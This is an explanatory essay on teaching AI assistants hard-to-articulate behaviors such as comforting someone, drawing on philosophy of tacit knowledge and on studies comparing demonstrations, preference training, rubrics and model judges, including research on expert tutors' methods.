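# Training AI behavior by example where the right action is hard to explain

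## Right actions that are easier to show than to explain

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text from an enormous amount of writing. The companies that build these models then train them further to behave as the companies want. They can describe the wanted behavior in writing, or they can show it through demonstrations, which are examples that usually pair a situation with a good reply. For much of what an assistant does, the choice hardly matters, because anyone can say what makes a sum or a date format correct. It matters more for tasks like comforting a friend, declining a request gracefully or calming a quarrel, which plenty of people can do but very few could write instructions for.

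Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning and they have to give a presentation at two o'clock. A poor reply might say, "I'm so sorry for your loss," and explain that grief is a natural process. It might then list seven tips, including deep breathing, drinking plenty of water and calling a pet-bereavement helpline, and wish the user luck with the talk. A good reply might say, "I'm so sorry about your dog. Having to present a few hours later sounds awful. Do you want to try to get out of it, or would you rather have help getting through it?"

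Most readers will see at once which reply is better, but it is hard to write a rule that explains why. "Express sympathy" doesn't separate the two, since both replies express it. "Keep it short" works here, but a user who wanted to spend an hour talking about the dog would find three sentences curt. "Ask what the person needs" is closer, but it would irritate someone who had just said what they needed. "No lists" fails when someone asks for a checklist. We can add exceptions to each rule, but those soon need exceptions of their own. The person who wrote the good reply probably didn't consult any of these rules.

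### Producing, recognizing, explaining

Knowing how to comfort someone involves at least three abilities: producing the right reply, recognizing it when someone else produces it, and explaining what makes it right. A person often has some of these abilities without the others. A nurse may be excellent at comforting patients but offer trainees only platitudes when they ask how she does it. Her patients can tell good comfort from bad, even if they aren't good at giving it.

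In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easier to recognize than to explain. The usual method was to write a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's movements, and have a learning algorithm push the score up. But it is hard to write a formula for a backflip, and hard for a person to demonstrate one by steering the robot's joints. So a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program fitted a scoring function to those choices and trained the robot to score highly on it. About 900 choices were enough, and they took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the robot they trained on it flipped less gracefully.

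A backflip is easy to recognize because everyone agrees on what one looks like. People can't even recognize a comforting reply as reliably, because whether it comforts depends on who is reading it and what their day has been like.

### What the philosophers claimed

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a true statement and then carrying it out. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim the position calls for or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve the problem, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too. At some point, a person has to be able to act intelligently without consulting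 another maxim. Similarly, a guide to bereavement might contain both "acknowledge the loss" and "help with the practical problem," but somebody would still have to see how much of each belongs in a reply to a person who is due to speak at two.

Ryle held that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that the practice comes before the rules. People extract rules from what skilled people already do, and the rules then serve beginners as "banisters for toddlers." He thought that behaving well and giving good advice about conduct were separate abilities, and that a person could have either one alone. He also distinguished drill from training. Drill gets a circus seal to perform without thinking, whereas training enables a pupil to spot mistakes and handle cases the teacher never covered. This distinction is close to the one between a model that has learned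 a skill and a model that has learned only the wording.

Most philosophers long accepted Ryle's distinction, but the opposing view, intellectualism, has revived in the last two decades or so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson proposed that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it is a way of doing it. They and others reply to Ryle's regress that people use facts without contemplating them, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically. Swimming is a harder case for them. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes it but still can't swim. Intellectualists answer that the learner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way, and critics object that grasping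 a fact "in a practical way" already requires know-how. The dispute matters less for teaching than it might seem to, because both sides accept that the instructor's sentence doesn't teach the learner to swim.

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, and means know-how that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cycling and swimming, which people can do with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they stay upright or afloat. In Polanyi's account, a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them, and turning attention to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball. He thought recognition works the same way. British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the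 result was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

Polanyi also observed that a teacher who can't define a thing can point to examples of it, but the learner then has to work out what the teacher means. A learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't put into words. Polanyi didn't dwell on learners who draw the wrong conclusion from the examples.

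His later slogan, that "we can know more than we can tell," leaves open what sort of "cannot" he had in mind. The sociologist Harry Collins took this up and divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sets out briefly:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or an expert doesn't realize what the novice needs to hear.
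- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. People can't use a description of it, but science can supply one.
- Collective tacit knowledge lives in a society's shared sense of what is appropriate. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over a great deal of the work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

The somatic kind hardly matters to an assistant that works in text. The good reply about the dog probably mixes the other two. Somebody could easily write down "notice how little time is left," but nobody thought to. How much sympathy a dog's death calls for from a stranger, and when it becomes cloying, is a collective matter that varies from place to place and may be hard to pick up from text alone. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne discuss physicists who decided to ignore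 a fringe paper, relying largely on tacit knowledge built up in talk within a closed group of experts. They argue that language models have no access to such talk.

For his best-known fieldwork, in the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone; they needed contact with people who had already built one. Some also succeeded without knowing why. The design worked only with a short lead at the top, which they had reproduced by copying existing lasers. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on Collins, questions whether this was knowledge of any kind, since nobody involved was sensitive to the length of the lead. The objection seems right, and it also applies to language models. A model that reproduces good replies may have copied a feature that makes them work without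 being able to detect when that feature has to change.

### Conduct that resists a code

Comfort is partly a moral matter, and a tradition going back to Aristotle makes the stronger claim that nobody could write the rules for such matters, however patient they were. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, through something like a perceptual capacity for seeing which fact about a situation stands out. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes the fact that matters is that somebody else has a right, and the kind person must see that too. Anyone who tried to reduce this outlook to rules would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically gave an answer they themselves thought was wrong, even though they hadn't changed their mind.

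McDowell noted that people learn this from sparse teaching. A pupil sees what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and then goes on to new ones. To show how odd this is, he borrowed an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit both the rule the teacher meant and another rule that differs only after that point. No finite stretch of correct behavior rules out such a difference. McDowell didn't want teachers to worry about such pupils. He thought people go on in the same way because they share a human nature and a form of life, including a sense of what resembles what. A language model has only part of that background, and only through text.

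In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) builds a moral theory on pointing to examples of good people. People used the word "gold" correctly for millennia before anyone knew its atomic structure, because they could point to a sample and mean whatever was the same stuff. She proposes that "good person" works the same way and means a person like the exemplars we point to. People pick out exemplars by admiration, tested by reflection and by other people's criticism, and they can do so without knowing what makes an exemplar good. They then learn morality mainly by imitation. She admits that a community's admiration may be badly misplaced, and that the right act for an ordinary person may not be one any exemplar would perform, since no exemplar has been in quite that person's position.

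In machine ethics, Berberich and Diepold (2018) proposed in *The Virtuous Machine* that machines could acquire human values by imitating moral exemplars. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, collects the objections: people disagree about who the exemplars are, and a machine that learns only by imitation will be no better than the people it imitates and may miss principles that nearly everyone accepts. The second objection is a good argument for keeping some written rules alongside the examples.

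### Too long to write down, or impossible?

One explanation of tacit knowledge is that a full description exists but is too long for anyone to write or use. A competing explanation is that no description would be enough. Collins partly accepts both, since he thinks relational and somatic tacit knowledge can be explained in principle but collective tacit knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee." Polanyi gave a formula for cycling, which says the rider must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human can ride by following it, though Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might.

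Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that it is impossible to describe everything a language model does in readable rules. Cheng reasons that such rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of 1980s program for which engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. According to Cheng, if-then rules can't capture a skill because its variables depend on one another continuously. For example, a butcher's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force behind it.

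This is a position paper with no experiment, and its argument has a gap. The expert systems that people managed to build were weaker than language models, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be weaker. Mutual dependence isn't an obstacle in itself either, since physicists write equations for mutually dependent quantities. These objections leave only the claim that no human could read or follow the complete description, which is closer to saying that the description is "too long" than Cheng wants.

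The moral version of the dispute is harder to settle. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* argues that no finite list could hold all the exceptions to moral rules. *Virtues and rules* answers that even people who reject general moral rules must accept rules in a thin sense, because any reason for acting can serve as one, so the disagreement is about how fine-grained the rules are. That may be true, but a rule fine-grained enough to fit one situation exactly doesn't help with the next. Rosalind Hursthouse, another virtue ethicist, offers broad rules that name virtues and vices, such as "do what is just." These are easy to write down, but they raise the problem of Ryle's chess player again, because it takes a just person to apply them.

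Machines may still be able to acquire these skills. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars, because driving rests on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Dreyfus may well have been right about the instructions, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, and their software learned much of what it does from recorded examples. The practical question for a developer is whether making a rulebook longer and better keeps helping or stops helping at some point, which experiments can measure.

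### The tools

Developers have a training method for each of the three abilities. If people can produce the right reply, a developer can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce given replies to given prompts. For each word in a demonstrated reply (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word), the procedure adjusts the model to make that word more probable, given the user's message and the preceding words. The basic procedure doesn't mark which words reflect the person's judgment, so "I'm so sorry" and the question about two o'clock count equally. This is the standard algorithm, though newer ones try to learn more from a handful of demonstrations.

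If people can recognize a better reply without being able to write it, the developer can use preference training, which trains a model to favor the replies that judges preferred in comparisons. Often this goes through a reward model, a second model that scores replies so that the first can learn to earn higher scores. The backflip experiment worked this way. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives replies A and B the scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

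1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the judges' choices as well as possible. The comparisons record which reply the judges preferred but not their reasons.

If people can explain what they want, they can write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a reply, such as "acknowledges the loss" or "offers practical help." They can apply the rubric themselves or use a model judge, a language model that rates or compares replies. Developers like model judges because they are far cheaper than a panel of people. But model judges have their own biases, and a model trained on their ratings or comparisons will learn them. For example, if a judge tends to rate longer replies higher, the model will learn to favor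 longer replies.

All of these depend on judges who mean roughly the same thing by "better," so researchers measure rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, independent judges give the same verdict on the same reply. Raw percentages can make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose two raters each approve 90% of replies. If they chose which replies to approve at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 86% is only slightly better than chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

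### Three demonstrations and the lessons that fit them

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) lists what a machine would need in order to learn from exemplars. One item is a way of learning traits, rather than single actions, from a small number of observations, and this is most of the difficulty.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on three demonstrations. The first is the good reply about the dog. In the second, a user has failed a driving test for the third time and has to tell their parents, and the reply is: "That's so disappointing, especially the third time. Do you want to work out what to say to them, or just complain about it for a minute?" In the third, a user's closest friend is moving abroad next week, and the reply is: "That sounds really sad, and a week is no time at all. Are you thinking about how to say goodbye, or about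 how you'll stay in touch?"

All three replies begin by naming the feeling, stay short and end with a question. The developer chose them to teach the model to find out what the person needs now, but they fit "use a sympathy phrase" and "be brief" just as well. Any combination of these three lessons fits too, which makes seven candidates. Each reply also offers exactly two options joined by "or," so a model could learn to do that.

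A new user writes: "My father died on Sunday. Please don't tell me you're sorry, I've had two days of that. I just need to move this week's three meetings to next week." A model that learned the sympathy phrase opens with "I'm so sorry for your loss", which the user asked it not to say. A model that learned brevity suggests emailing everyone to propose a new time, which is short and nearly useless. A model that learned to find out what the person needs drafts the three emails, because the user has already said what they need. Of the three replies, this one looks least like the demonstrations, since it contains no sympathy, is longer than any of them and needn't end with a question.

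A sympathy phrase in this example is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but doesn't make it right. Surface style (wording, length, tone and format, as distinct from the judgment about what the situation calls for) contains many possible shortcuts because people who write good replies tend to write them in similar ways. Varying the demonstrations can rule some of these out. Adding a good reply without any sympathy phrase eliminates four of the seven candidates, and adding a long one leaves only the lesson the developer intended. But this count assumes a complete list of the features that might mislead, which nobody has. The model may therefore still learn a wrong rule that fits every demonstration, just as McDowell's pupil may be following the wrong rule even though his answers are correct up to 1000.

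The sensible lesson may still be the easiest one for a language model to pick up from the three demonstrations, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of text in which people comfort each other, well and badly. The developer can check whether it learned that lesson with a held-out test, which uses situations unlike those in training. Those situations have to differ in a way that separates the possible lessons. Testing the model on a fourth user with sad news and no special request would reveal almost nothing, because a model that had learned only to say "I'm so sorry" and stop after three sentences could pass. The message about the father does separate the lessons, but somebody had to suspect what the model might have learned instead before they could write it.

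## How much of a shared preference can be written down

If people judge stories or proofs by standards they can't fully state, a list of stated criteria should predict their verdicts less well than a model trained on the verdicts. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 42 prediction tasks built from 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments in seven fields (coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humor).

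The data consists of 317 million judgments that people had already made for their own reasons, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, which stories an editor picked for a best-of list, or how many readers upvoted a joke. Most come from totals of votes and clicks, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions. These judgments have an advantage over ratings collected for a study, because people who know they are being studied tend to favor reasons they can put into words.

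### Three predictors

The study treats a preference as the sum of four parts. For the question of whether other researchers will cite a paper, a program can check the first part, such as whether the experiments run. A judge with a rubric can assess the second, such as whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. A model can learn the third, which may include elegant presentation, only from examples of papers that people did and didn't cite. The fourth is noise, which includes purely personal taste.

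To measure the first three parts, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors for each task:

- The first uses only programs, for example one that counts how many software tests a code change fixes or breaks.
- The second adds rubrics. A model judge reads the text and scores it on one criterion at a time, and another model learns from past verdicts how to combine the scores. This second model never sees the text.
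- The third, which they call the full model, is a language model fine-tuned on the texts and the verdicts. It may also use the criterion scores if they help.

Most of the work went into making the second predictor as strong as possible. Four automated methods searched for criteria. In one, a language model reads texts and their verdicts, proposes criteria that would explain why the verdicts differ, and tries again on the texts those criteria got wrong. The predictor also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in professional guides, rubrics and community rules.

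The measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the preference that people can state is then

(AUC of programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, programs alone predict upvotes with an AUC of 0.609, programs and rubrics together reach 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the stated share of the full model's gain over chance is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part the full model predicts and the stated criteria don't. The increase from 0.609 to 0.665 is the verifiability gap, the part that can be written in a rubric but that a program can't check.

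### Shortcuts and missing criteria

If the full model relied on shortcuts, the measured articulability gap would be too large. To look for shortcuts, the researchers scrambled the words of each text and scored it again. A criterion that supposedly measures a joke's surprise ending should stop working on scrambled jokes. If it still works, it is probably measuring vocabulary or length. The researchers also checked whether each criterion still predicted the verdict among texts of similar length, date or topic. Finally, a language model judged whether each criterion related to the quality of the work or only to how the data came about.

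In one test, a footnote mark was added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, then described in a criterion that sounded like good craft: "typographic closure after the punchline." The audit caught it, but the scrambling step alone did not.

Once Spangher and colleagues had a list of shortcuts, they deleted some from the texts and made comparisons only within groups that shared others. For the rest, they subtracted from the full model's score whatever the shortcuts could predict. This lowers the full model's score on the Reddit stories from 0.792 to 0.737, which still beats the rubrics, but the full model stayed ahead in only three of the 13 tasks in this analysis. They consider the other ten uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality. A longer story, for example, may also be a better one. That is a fair point, but their headline figures for the stated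 share use the scores from before the subtraction. With the lower score, the stated share for Reddit stories rises from 57% to about 70%. For most tasks, it is unclear how much of the gap between the full model and the rubrics is taste and how much is shortcuts.

The gap would also be too large if the search had missed good criteria. To estimate what it missed, the researchers borrowed capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If nearly every animal in the last night's traps belongs to a known species, there are probably few left to find. Here the "species" are criteria. Let *μ* be the fraction of proposals in the last round of searching that were new, and let *G* be the AUC that the search has added so far. The undiscovered criteria should then be worth at most

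*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*).

For the Reddit stories, *μ* is 0.367 and *G* is 0.015, so the missing criteria should add no more than 0.009. This would bring the rubrics to at most 0.674, far below the full model.

The formula rests on the shaky assumption that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested this by cutting off past searches early and comparing the bound with what later rounds added. According to a footnote, the bound held at all 30 cutoff points, but the full table in the appendix shows that it held at only 18. It did better from the third round onward, holding at 13 of 16 cutoffs. In a harder test, the researchers ran other published methods for finding criteria, and in 10 of 13 tasks the criteria those methods found added more than the bound allowed.

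Adding both those criteria and the bound cuts the average gap across the 13 tasks from 38% to 21%. The gap disappears on one task (predicting the BBC's most-read articles), is nearly zero on another, and remains on the other eleven. The 21% is the better estimate because it makes every allowance for the stated criteria, though it still doesn't include the subtraction for shortcuts.

### Which fields have large gaps

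The table shows one task from each field, where possible one judged by a crowd. The AUCs come from Spangher and colleagues, who used their own criteria and did not adjust for any that were missing.

| Task | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing: story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Academia: citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
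| Mathematics: votes on answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Humor: joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Journalism: BBC most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
| Law: agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Coding: votes on answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |

The gap averages about 39% in both academic peer review and creative writing, and between 11% and 15% in the other five fields. In peer review, it is large for predicting acceptance, selection for a featured talk and citations. The creative-writing average is less reliable because it covers only two tasks, both of which measure popularity. There was no gap in predicting which very short stories a guest editor would put on a top-50 list.

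The paper's introduction is inconsistent about humor, first grouping it with the fields where people can state the least and then calling it highly articulable. The results support the second description. Across the five humor tasks with a full model, the stated share ranges from 68% to 96%, with a median of 85%. Programs alone capture a median of 30%. So a judge can recognize a well-built misdirection from a written description, but nobody has managed to write a program that checks for one.

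Gaps also tend to be larger when more people take part in each judgment. Across 28 tasks, the rank correlation is 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers connect this to Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group. According to an appendix, however, the number of people judging is what the model has to predict for upvotes and citations, and for the other tasks it mostly reflects whether the judge was an editor, a committee or a crowd. The correlation may therefore only mean that popularity is harder to explain than an editor's choice.

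Two people also read texts that the full model had rated much higher than the rubrics had, and tried to describe what those texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist, or a new idea. The full model has trained on thousands of texts from the same source, whereas the judge scores one text at a time and may not know which ideas are overused there. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the judge hasn't read, and have little to do with whether the preference can be put into words.

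### What happens when the rubric chooses

Developers use rubrics to choose between replies as well as to describe them, but in 13 of 16 tasks the full model picked people's favorite from a group more often than the rubrics did. When the two disagreed about which paper in a group became highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubrics.

The researchers then had three language models write new texts, and had both predictors rank them alongside human texts. On average, the full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile of the rubric predictor's ranking, while the rubric predictor's top-ranked text was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric predictor gave a higher rank to a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue. That scene got top marks for escalation and payoff and zero for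 voice. The full model gave a higher rank to a first-person account with no dialogue, which had the opposite scores.

Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people optimize for it. They conclude that selecting for stated criteria loses some of the unstated preference, while selecting with the full model keeps most of the stated part. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because no person judged the new texts and the researchers didn't train a model on either predictor's scores. Some asymmetry is also to be expected, because the full model can take the stated criteria into account, while the rubric predictor has only those criteria.

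They say they have measured a gap but have not shown that tacit knowledge causes it. They argue for that cause by elimination, since the gap remained when they tried more criteria, better instructions, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores. But no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper about generating rubrics, describes rubrics from earlier automated methods as too coarse and repetitive, so a skilled person might well write better ones.

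### Seventy comparisons

Some evidence points the other way. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, recovered a useful rubric from just 70 pairs of replies, each labeled to show the better one. Their method, Auto-Rubric, has a language model write criteria that explain the choice in a pair. A judge then applies those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong reply, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

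Many of the resulting criteria are near-duplicates. The method turns each criterion into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and builds a smaller set by repeatedly adding the criterion that contributes the most new meaning. It stops when additions no longer help, which happened after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria. Finally, it sorts these under five headings: factual accuracy, following the user's requirements, clarity, full coverage, and fidelity to the story or context.

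With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the better reply 80.9% of the time on RewardBench2, a standard test for judges, up from 74.4% without it. A reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. The strongest trained reward model averaged 90.9% over four tests, compared with 84.6% for Qwen3-8B with the rubric.

Five headings could beat 26 million comparisons despite the 39% gap because the small judge relied on more than the rubric. It already averaged 81.8% with no rubric, so most of its ability to judge replies came from its earlier training. The 70 pairs mainly specified what to focus on. The judge also read both replies in full, with the rubric as a guide, and could respond to things the rubric doesn't mention. The rubric predictor in the larger study takes only a row of scores as input.

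This can't be the whole explanation, because Spangher and colleagues also tried giving their predictor a single overall verdict from the judge, and that didn't account for the gap. The difference between the tests probably matters more. RewardBench2 covers areas such as factual errors, math, safety and precise instructions, where the better reply is usually better for a reason someone can name. But nobody can point to an error that explains why one competent story got 2,000 upvotes and another got 12.

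Even when people and a model share a rubric, they may weigh its items differently depending on the situation, as *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. A reward model can learn those weights from people's choices, but a judge following a rubric has to guess them.

But learning from choices brings back the problem of shortcuts. Xie and colleagues trained one chatbot on preferences labeled by their rubric-guided judge and another using a leading reward model. In a standard head-to-head test, the rubric-trained chatbot won 54.2% of the time and the other won 55.1%. Correcting for style raised the rubric-trained chatbot's win rate to 57.0% and lowered the other's to 50.3%. At least some of what the reward model had learned from millions of choices was to favor surface style.

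### None of the seven fields is comforting

None of this work tested comforting someone, declining a request or mediating a quarrel. The method could still apply to these tasks, since a developer with enough verdicts on comforting replies, for example, could build the same three predictors, look for shortcuts and measure the remaining gap. The percentages are much less likely to hold, because they vary widely even within creative writing.

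The study is about preferences that many people share, and it counts purely personal taste as noise. But when comforting someone, that person's taste can determine what helps. Jokes about her husband may be a relief to one widow and unbearable to another.

The study also measures only how well a model recognizes good work. Even if there were no gap for comforting, this would show only that someone could write a good scoring sheet for comforting replies. A model would still have to learn to produce them.

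## What expert tutors do and what they say they do

A tutor told a child that Mike had 4 cookies and ate 3, and asked how many were left. The child said 10. The tutor replied, "Well, That was a good try. Plus one point for your responses." An experienced teacher who later read the conversation wrote, "Great try! Let's try to draw a picture," and suggested starting with 4 cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate. A developer who wants a model to tutor like the teacher could collect many such replies or ask teachers to explain how they choose them.

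The exchange comes from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses 700 real conversations from a text-based tutoring service. The children were in first to fifth grade, mostly at schools serving low-income families in the southern United States. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake and the novice tutor's reply. The researchers found the mistakes by searching for stock phrases that tutors used in response, such as "not quite," "good try" and "effort." Experienced math teachers then wrote the reply they would have given.

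In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer the teachers' method from their replies in these conversations. They then tested whether the model's account was more useful than the teachers' own. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance.

### Asking experts how they do it

The obvious way to learn an expert's method is to ask about it in an interview. Experts can also say what they are thinking as they work, but both approaches miss a lot. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) asked three surgeons known in their department as outstanding teachers to think aloud while performing a colonoscopy in front of a trainee. The surgeons explained how to do between 26% and 50% of the essential steps and mentioned between 25% and 43% of the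 decisions, such as how hard to push without causing harm.

Other studies of surgeons give similar figures. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports that surgeons who described an operation without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

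Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering what experts leave out when they explain their work. An analyst might play back a recording and ask the expert about each choice. *Designing for implementation*, a study of hospital trauma care, combines two common versions. In one, the analyst takes people back through a difficult case they handled. In the other, the analyst breaks routine work into parts and asks what each part requires. In the airway study, such prompting raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%. But Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that the analysis takes 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of expertise.

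The figure of about 70% for decisions comes from small studies, and the airway list contained only five decisions. Researchers also count omissions against a list compiled from interviews with experts, so the list leaves out anything that no expert managed to say. The figure therefore mostly measures what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't.

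For the tutoring data, two teachers first rewrote batches of about 20 replies. They then met a researcher to discuss what they had noticed in each conversation, how they wanted to react and why. Over several months this became a three-step method, which two other teachers could also use:

1. Infer the type of error, for example a guess, a careless slip or a misread question.
2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
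3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student.

Wang and colleagues found that the method helped GPT-4, an OpenAI model, when an expert or the model itself applied it to the conversation at hand. Teachers compared replies with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 meant equally good. GPT-4 averaged 0.51 on its own and 0.83 when the prompt included an expert's decisions about that conversation. It did equally well, at 0.84, when it chose from the same menus itself, but averaged only 0.26 with random decisions. The experts' own replies averaged 1.02.

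### The guidance and the two tests

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps, which included acknowledging the student's effort at the start, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. The researchers compared this guidance with guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations, with the teachers' three-step method, and with no guidance. They also tried limiting the extracted guidance to three steps, to match the teachers' format.

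In one conversation, a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2 and the child answers 99. Without guidance, GPT-4o began, "I see where the confusion might have come from," but didn't identify the source. It then did the whole calculation and gave the answer, 56. With model-written guidance, it left the child something to work out. It wrote, "Let's take another look at that. What is 6 times 9," followed by a question about what the child would get after adding 2.

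In the first test, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 conversations that it hadn't used to extract guidance. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring math each replied to five conversations. GPT-4o graded all the replies from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- A useful reply helps the student learn from the mistake and correct it without being handed the answer.
- A caring reply expresses kindness or concern.
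- A human-sounding reply doesn't read as if a machine wrote it.

The table gives results averaged over the three criteria. A negative number in the third column means that the novices scored above the experts.

| Guidance | GPT-4o: points above no guidance | Novices: points below experts | Number of novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.69 | 99 |
| Written without seeing conversations | 0.43 | 0.38 | 85 |
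| Teachers' three-step method | 0.47 | 0.31 | 87 |
| Extracted, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.37 | 94 |
| Extracted, no limit | 0.72 | −0.12 | 91 |

The extracted guidance did best in both tests, though the lead of novices who used it over the experts is well within the margin of error. If we leave out sounding human and count only the other two criteria, these novices scored 0.24 below the experts and 0.41 above novices with the teachers' method. The 95% interval for that 0.41 lead runs from about 0.03 to 0.80, so it could be tiny.

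Everyone in the second test, including the novices without guidance, first saw the same three expert replies. The guided groups also saw explanations of how the replies followed their guidance. The novices who saw only the replies did worst. Some of this difference may come from the study's exclusions, since Cho and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check about the guidance or didn't follow instructions. They removed between 6 and 15 of the 100 participants in each guided group, but only one from the unguided group.

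### Can GPT-4o grade tutors?

To check the grading, eight people with tutoring experience scored 40 replies, with six of them scoring each reply. Cho and colleagues measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. For the average of six tutors' scores, it was 0.81 on one set of 20 replies and 0.77 on the other. The standard conversion gives about 0.4 for a single tutor's scores, and only about 0.2 when a single tutor scores whether a reply sounds human.

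The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the tutors' averages was 0.71 overall. It was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54) or sounding human (0.53). This agreement is good enough to separate strong replies from weak ones. But the 40 replies came from seven sources, including experts and novices, so there were too few from each to show whether tutors would notice a quarter-point difference between two kinds of guidance.

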